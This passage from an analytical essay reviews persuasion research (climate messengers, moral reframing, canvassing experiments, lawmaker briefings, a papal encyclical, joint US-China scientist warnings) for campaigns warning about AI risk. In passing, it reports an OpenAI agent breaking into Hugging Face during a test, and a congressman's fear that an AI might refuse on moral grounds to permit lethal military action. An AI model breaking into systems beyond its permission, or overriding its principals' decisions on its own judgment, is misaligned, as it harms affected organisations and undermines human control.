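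A speaker who shares no identity with an audience can still appeal to its values. For example, an atheist could tell a church group that no company should gamble with God's creation. But if the listeners think the atheist is only pretending to care about creation, they have a new reason to distrust the speaker. A similar suspicion may explain why security arguments for climate action angered sceptical readers.

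People may reject a good argument because accepting it would mean admitting a mistake or giving in to pressure. A speaker who asks for their opinion and listens without judging may make it easier for them to change their minds, but this attention can also look to them like a sales technique.

### Republicans who warn about the climate

Climate change divides Americans by party far more than AI does, which makes it a good subject for testing whether people listen more to their own side. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, recruited 1,850 people online. Everyone read a short appeal for climate action that stressed either the environment or national security. The appeal either named no particular source or came from Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military leaders or climate scientists. About 185 people read each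 of the ten versions.

The 274 Republicans who read the environmental version gave these average answers:

| Who made the appeal | Climate change threatens the environment (1–5) | Support for clean energy laws (1–7) | Human-caused climate change is a hoax (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No particular source | 3.08 | 4.76 | 3.52 |
| Republican leaders | 3.58 | 5.27 | 3.36 |
| Military leaders | 3.25 | 4.92 | 4.06 |
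| Climate scientists | 3.13 | 4.87 | 3.95 |
| Democratic leaders | 2.98 | 4.83 | 4.12 |

Republican readers took the threat of climate change most seriously when Republican leaders described it. When Democratic leaders made the same appeal, more Republican readers leaned towards calling climate change a hoax.

These differences are less certain than they look. With about 55 Republicans in each group, the margin of error for a comparison with the top row is about 0.5 on the first question and 0.7 on the other two. Bolsen and colleagues used a lenient test and marked 14 of their 56 comparisons among Republicans as significant, but chance alone would produce about 11. The results for Republican leaders are more convincing taken together, since 12 of the 14 comparisons went in the predicted direction and the other two were almost zero.

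The largest effect was on perceived bias. Republicans who read the security version from their own leaders were much less likely to think that politics drives climate research (a drop of 0.96 on a seven-point scale). But their view of the threat and their support for clean energy laws barely changed. Removing suspicion of a speaker's motives may therefore not be enough to make people accept the warning.

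The two parties' leaders also differed in how surprising they were. A Republican leader who warns about climate change is speaking against expectation, which makes any speaker more persuasive. The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, describes another experiment that helps separate surprise from shared identity. When a Republican politician corrected false claims about climate science, Republicans found the politician more convincing than a scientist. Democrats also agreed more when the correction came from a Republican, which shared party loyalty can't explain.

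Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tested conservative messengers in the field by running online video advertisements for a month in two congressional districts, one in Missouri and one in Georgia. They chose the districts for their mix of Democrats and Republicans (Good Morning America, *Tailoring climate change messaging for conservatives could shift understanding of crisis*). The speakers included evangelical Christians and retired members of the military (The Journalist's Resource, *After an experimental online advertising campaign, Republicans shifted their views*). The researchers surveyed 1,600 people, and *Tailored messaging increases understanding of climate change* (2021) reports that the campaign raised Republicans' understanding of the dangers of climate change by several percentage points.

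Compared with a survey experiment, this is better evidence that conservative messengers can work in ordinary life, where people can ignore an advertisement. But the videos combined conservative speakers with arguments chosen for conservatives, so it's unclear which of the two mattered. The researchers also didn't measure how long the effect lasted.

### Arguments from the audience's own values

The psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer call the second approach moral reframing. *Moral reframing* (Feinberg and Willer, 2019) reviews it as a way to persuade people across political divides. For example, a campaigner might defend same-sex marriage to conservatives as good for families and the nation, or military spending to liberals as a route to social equality. In six earlier studies, Feinberg and Willer found that people usually argue from their own values, even when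 trying to persuade opponents, and that arguments from the opponents' values typically work better. Most later experiments, though not all, had similar results.

*Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* is the study closest to AI. It reports three experiments, with 4,756 Americans in total, on messages opposing crime surveillance technology and algorithms that help employers choose staff. Both moral and practical arguments persuaded people. The moral arguments also made people see the issue more as a matter of right and wrong, which can make them less willing to compromise, while the practical arguments made people see it less that way.

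That side effect could matter a lot for a slowdown, because companies and governments would have to negotiate it. A voter who thinks building powerful AI is immoral may reject a treaty that permits some of it. Someone who accepts the warning on practical grounds might be a less passionate supporter but find it easier to back a partial agreement.

### Long conversations

In Kalla and Broockman (2019), *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters in three field experiments. The first concerned immigrants living in the United States without permission. Canvassers had one of three conversations with each voter:

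- In the full version, which lasted about 11 minutes, they asked the voter's opinion, listened without judging, exchanged personal stories and made arguments. They asked, for instance, about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion.
- In the short version, which lasted about five minutes, they made the same arguments but left out the stories.
- In the placebo version, they chatted for about a minute about something else.

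The researchers then surveyed the voters several times over the following months without telling them the surveys were connected to the visit. The full conversation improved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least four months. If 50 voters in 100 had been on the favourable side before, about 53 would be afterwards. The short conversation had no detectable effect.

That is about half the gap in opinion that Bingaman and colleagues found between their hopeful and frightening sentences about AI, but they measured opinions straight away. Lasting change also took a lot of canvassing. If three voters in 100 change sides, canvassers need to speak to about 33,000 people to win over 1,000. In the first experiment they reached only 30% of the voters assigned to them, so at that rate they would have to try to reach about 110,000.

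Kalla and Broockman think the full conversation worked because people see stories as less manipulative than arguments and feel less need to defend themselves when nobody is judging them. But the full conversation added both stories and listening, so the experiment couldn't show whether each was necessary.

In a later field experiment, *Listen for a change*, trained canvassers held video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans, also about immigration. The researchers randomly varied whether the canvasser told a persuasive story and, separately, whether the canvasser listened well. Good listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser and made them think harder about the subject, but it did not make them more persuaded. The story reduced prejudice just as much without good listening, and the effect was still there five weeks later. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce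 Prejudice* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) likewise suggests that hearing about another person's experiences is valuable.

Rapport, in the everyday sense of getting on well, may therefore do little to change minds once a conversation has started. It could still matter beforehand, since people who dislike a campaigner may refuse to talk. An experiment on people who have already agreed to take part would miss this effect.

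### What would have to hold for AI

None of the experiments on climate messengers or long conversations concerned AI, and the effects may be smaller for AI warnings. A conservative messenger helps with climate change because many Republicans associate the warning with Democrats. AI warnings have less of that problem, since most Trump voters in the Politico poll took the danger seriously. The messenger's party should matter more if the president's attacks on the warnings turn AI into a partisan issue.

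Personal stories about AI risk are also harder to find than the stories canvassers tell about immigrants' lives, because nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Someone who lost a job to AI or whose company suffered an AI-enabled break-in could tell a true story, but it would support a warning about present harm better than one about extinction.

Few Americans rank AI among their main political issues, so a campaigner would mainly need to make them care more about it. But the climate and immigration experiments measured people's opinions on those issues, not how high a priority they gave them. An evangelical pastor might persuade a congregation that AI is dangerous, and its members might still base their votes on food prices.

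### Briefing British lawmakers

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) is the most detailed account of personal contact in an AI campaign. In it, Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prohibit superintelligence, describes about half a year of meetings with members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She estimates that 80% to 85% of them knew only a little about AI, mostly from occasionally using chatbots.

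García Martínez used rapport to get lawmakers to listen, but relied on scientists' credibility to persuade them. She smiled, learned names and asked lawmakers about their own concerns. She found that if she simply said AI might cause extinction, they would ask why they should believe her, so she began with the one-sentence statement of 2023 and let them read the signatures. Some were surprised that the heads of AI companies had signed it, and she told them she had been too. If they suspected the companies of hype, she pointed to Hinton, Bengio and the employees who had given up shares to speak out.

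A third of the lawmakers agreed to support ControlAI's campaign publicly. García Martínez measures success by public support because politicians are polite and rarely say that a meeting has wasted their time. This measure is sensible and more demanding than a survey answer, since voters and colleagues can hold a politician to a public position. The lawmakers' support also proved parliamentary staff and some MPs wrong, as they had told her that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

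However, a signature doesn't show exactly what a lawmaker believes. The campaign statement says that leading scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, which is true whether or not they are right. It also says that superintelligence would compromise security, and it calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. A lawmaker who thought extinction far-fetched could sign to hold ministers to that promise.

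We also don't know how many would have signed without a briefing. The lawmakers had agreed to a meeting about AI, and García Martínez had at first sought out those already interested in the subject. The briefings added 18 percentage points if 15% would have signed after reading an email, but only about three if 30% would have.

ControlAI could have measured the effect of its briefings without holding more of them. García Martínez had held 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, according to her *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Suppose she had randomly chosen half of 140 willing lawmakers to brief immediately and emailed the statement to the rest, who would be briefed three months later. If 33% of the first group and 15% of the second had signed by then, the difference would be 18 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points, enough to show that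 the briefings had some effect.

More than 100 lawmakers had signed by that February, but dividing that number by the 140 briefings doesn't give a success rate. García Martínez says the first ten signatures were the hardest. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing her to colleagues, constituents wrote in, and some lawmakers ControlAI had never contacted got involved. Many of the later signers may have been following fellow politicians, which would be an effect of shared identity rather than of the briefings. García Martínez also credits events outside Parliament, such as sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI.

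ControlAI depends on supporters who want its campaign to work, so it has an interest in describing the campaign favourably. Her explanation for the signatures is harder to check than the signatures themselves, which are public.

### A pope and a Republican senator

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV presented his first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, and devoted it to AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) compares it with what Pope Francis did for climate change. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* reports that Leo fears AI will deepen inequality, weaken human relationships and concentrate power. The warning was mostly not about extinction, so someone could share these concerns and still doubt that machines will escape human control.

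No published survey appears to have measured whether the encyclical changed Catholics' minds about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center happened to survey the same Americans before and after it, and national opinion hardly moved. Catholics' opinions could still have changed, because Catholics make up only about a fifth of American adults. If 10% of them had changed their minds, the national figure would have moved by only two points, well within the survey's margin of error.

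Research on Pope Francis's 2015 climate encyclical suggests that a pope's influence has limits. Nan Li and colleagues surveyed Americans just before and after its release and found no broad rise in concern among Catholics. Conservative Catholics who had heard of the encyclical tended to doubt the pope's credibility on climate change instead, and many kept their political view when it conflicted with their loyalty to him. Edward Maibach and colleagues, however, reported that Americans had become more worried about the climate after the pope spoke out.

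Pope Leo may have an easier task, because Catholic conservatives have less reason to see a warning about AI as an attack on their party. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended the presentation. His presence could have reassured people who wondered whether the Church understood the technology, but it could also have given critics of AI companies a reason to think Anthropic was using the pope.

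Some Republican politicians also warn about AI. After the Hugging Face hack, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and called the test that led to it "reckless", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In April, members of both parties described their fears at a House roundtable. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, reports that John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces take lethal action. McGuire was describing a loss of control over AI in terms that a conservative audience might find more natural than extinction. Nobody seems to have tested whether Hawley or McGuire persuades Republican voters better than a scientist does.

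### Scientists from rival countries

When American and Chinese scientists issue a joint warning, people in each country hear it from their own scientists. This should also weaken suspicion of a national motive, since the same warning can hardly be meant to give each country an advantage over the other.

Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* cites the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell asked scientists from both sides of the Cold War to warn about nuclear weapons together, as human beings rather than members of a nation. The International Dialogues on AI Safety follow the same idea, and their founders include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from China. At the fifth meeting, in London, participants asked governments to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat, according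 to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

The signers' agreement is good evidence that the warning isn't propaganda for either country. It doesn't rule out every shared bias, because the signers belong to one profession and many of them know each other. Yao, for example, signed the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. A fourth declaration by much the same people adds less evidence than the first did.

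There is little sign that the meetings have changed policy on their own. The scientists met in Venice in 2024, yet the two governments held no official talks on AI between May 2024 and the summer of 2026. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, describes a joint warning that scholars from both countries gave on 30 April 2026. Trump and Xi agreed the next month to start a dialogue. The scholars may have helped, but so may the spring's news about Claude Mythos, and the timing doesn't show how much either contributed.

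In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) called for practical cooperation nine days before Amodei's essay. In the Chinese version, from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, she writes that scientists have already discussed many of the technical problems and that the main obstacle is political. She also cites reports that a Chinese open-source model helped to contain the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face. If the reports are true, such a story might persuade both publics that they face a common danger. Xiao later became one of the Chinese critics of Amodei's plan, and her objection clearly didn't come from indifference to AI risk.

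A survey experiment could test whether joint warnings persuade the public. Researchers would show American and Chinese respondents the same warning, attributed to American scientists, Chinese scientists or both together, then ask separately how serious the danger is and whether they support a joint slowdown. The joint warning might do best in both countries, or it might do worse than a warning from each country's own scientists if people distrust anyone who works with the other side.

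### One message for several audiences

The climate research suggests that some messengers trusted by one group put off another, but not all do. In Bolsen and colleagues' experiment, Democrats who read the environmental appeal from Republican leaders supported clean energy laws almost as strongly as those who saw no source. Democrats' support had averaged 6.45 out of 7, so it had plenty of room to fall. The conservative speakers in Goldberg's advertisements don't seem to have put Democrats off either. According to The Journalist's Resource, 93% of Democrats who saw the videos said global warming was real, compared with 87% of those who did not. Democratic leaders, by contrast, seemed to make some Republicans more suspicious.

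The safest messenger may therefore be someone from the group expected to reject the warning, since the other group already agrees. On AI, that is increasingly a Republican like Hawley. Senator Bernie Sanders, who convened the April event on Capitol Hill, can reach the left, but his name and the presence of Chinese scholars could each lead a conservative to dismiss what the scientists said there.

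García Martínez advises against changing the message to please a party, because lawmakers talk to each other and will notice. Campaigners who instead send each audience its own speaker with its own arguments run this risk. She reports that party mattered less in her meetings than she had expected, and less than a lawmaker's background in computing or experience of environmental problems.

Giving each party a different version of a warning can backfire if people discover that the versions contradict each other. As a hypothetical example, suppose a single message raises belief in the danger by 5 percentage points and separate messages raise it by 8, but people who discover a contradiction end up 10 points below where they started. Separate messages then do better only if fewer than one person in six discovers the contradiction. Politicians and journalists are far more likely than ordinary voters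 to compare versions.

A campaigner can talk to a union about jobs and to a church about human dignity, and each could read the other's leaflet without feeling deceived. Different versions of a warning conflict when their remedies are incompatible, as when one audience hears that everyone must slow down and another hears that America must stay ahead. Putting both promises in one document avoids the charge of deception but doesn't resolve the conflict, as Amodei found when Beijing objected to the chip controls that were supposed to reassure Americans.
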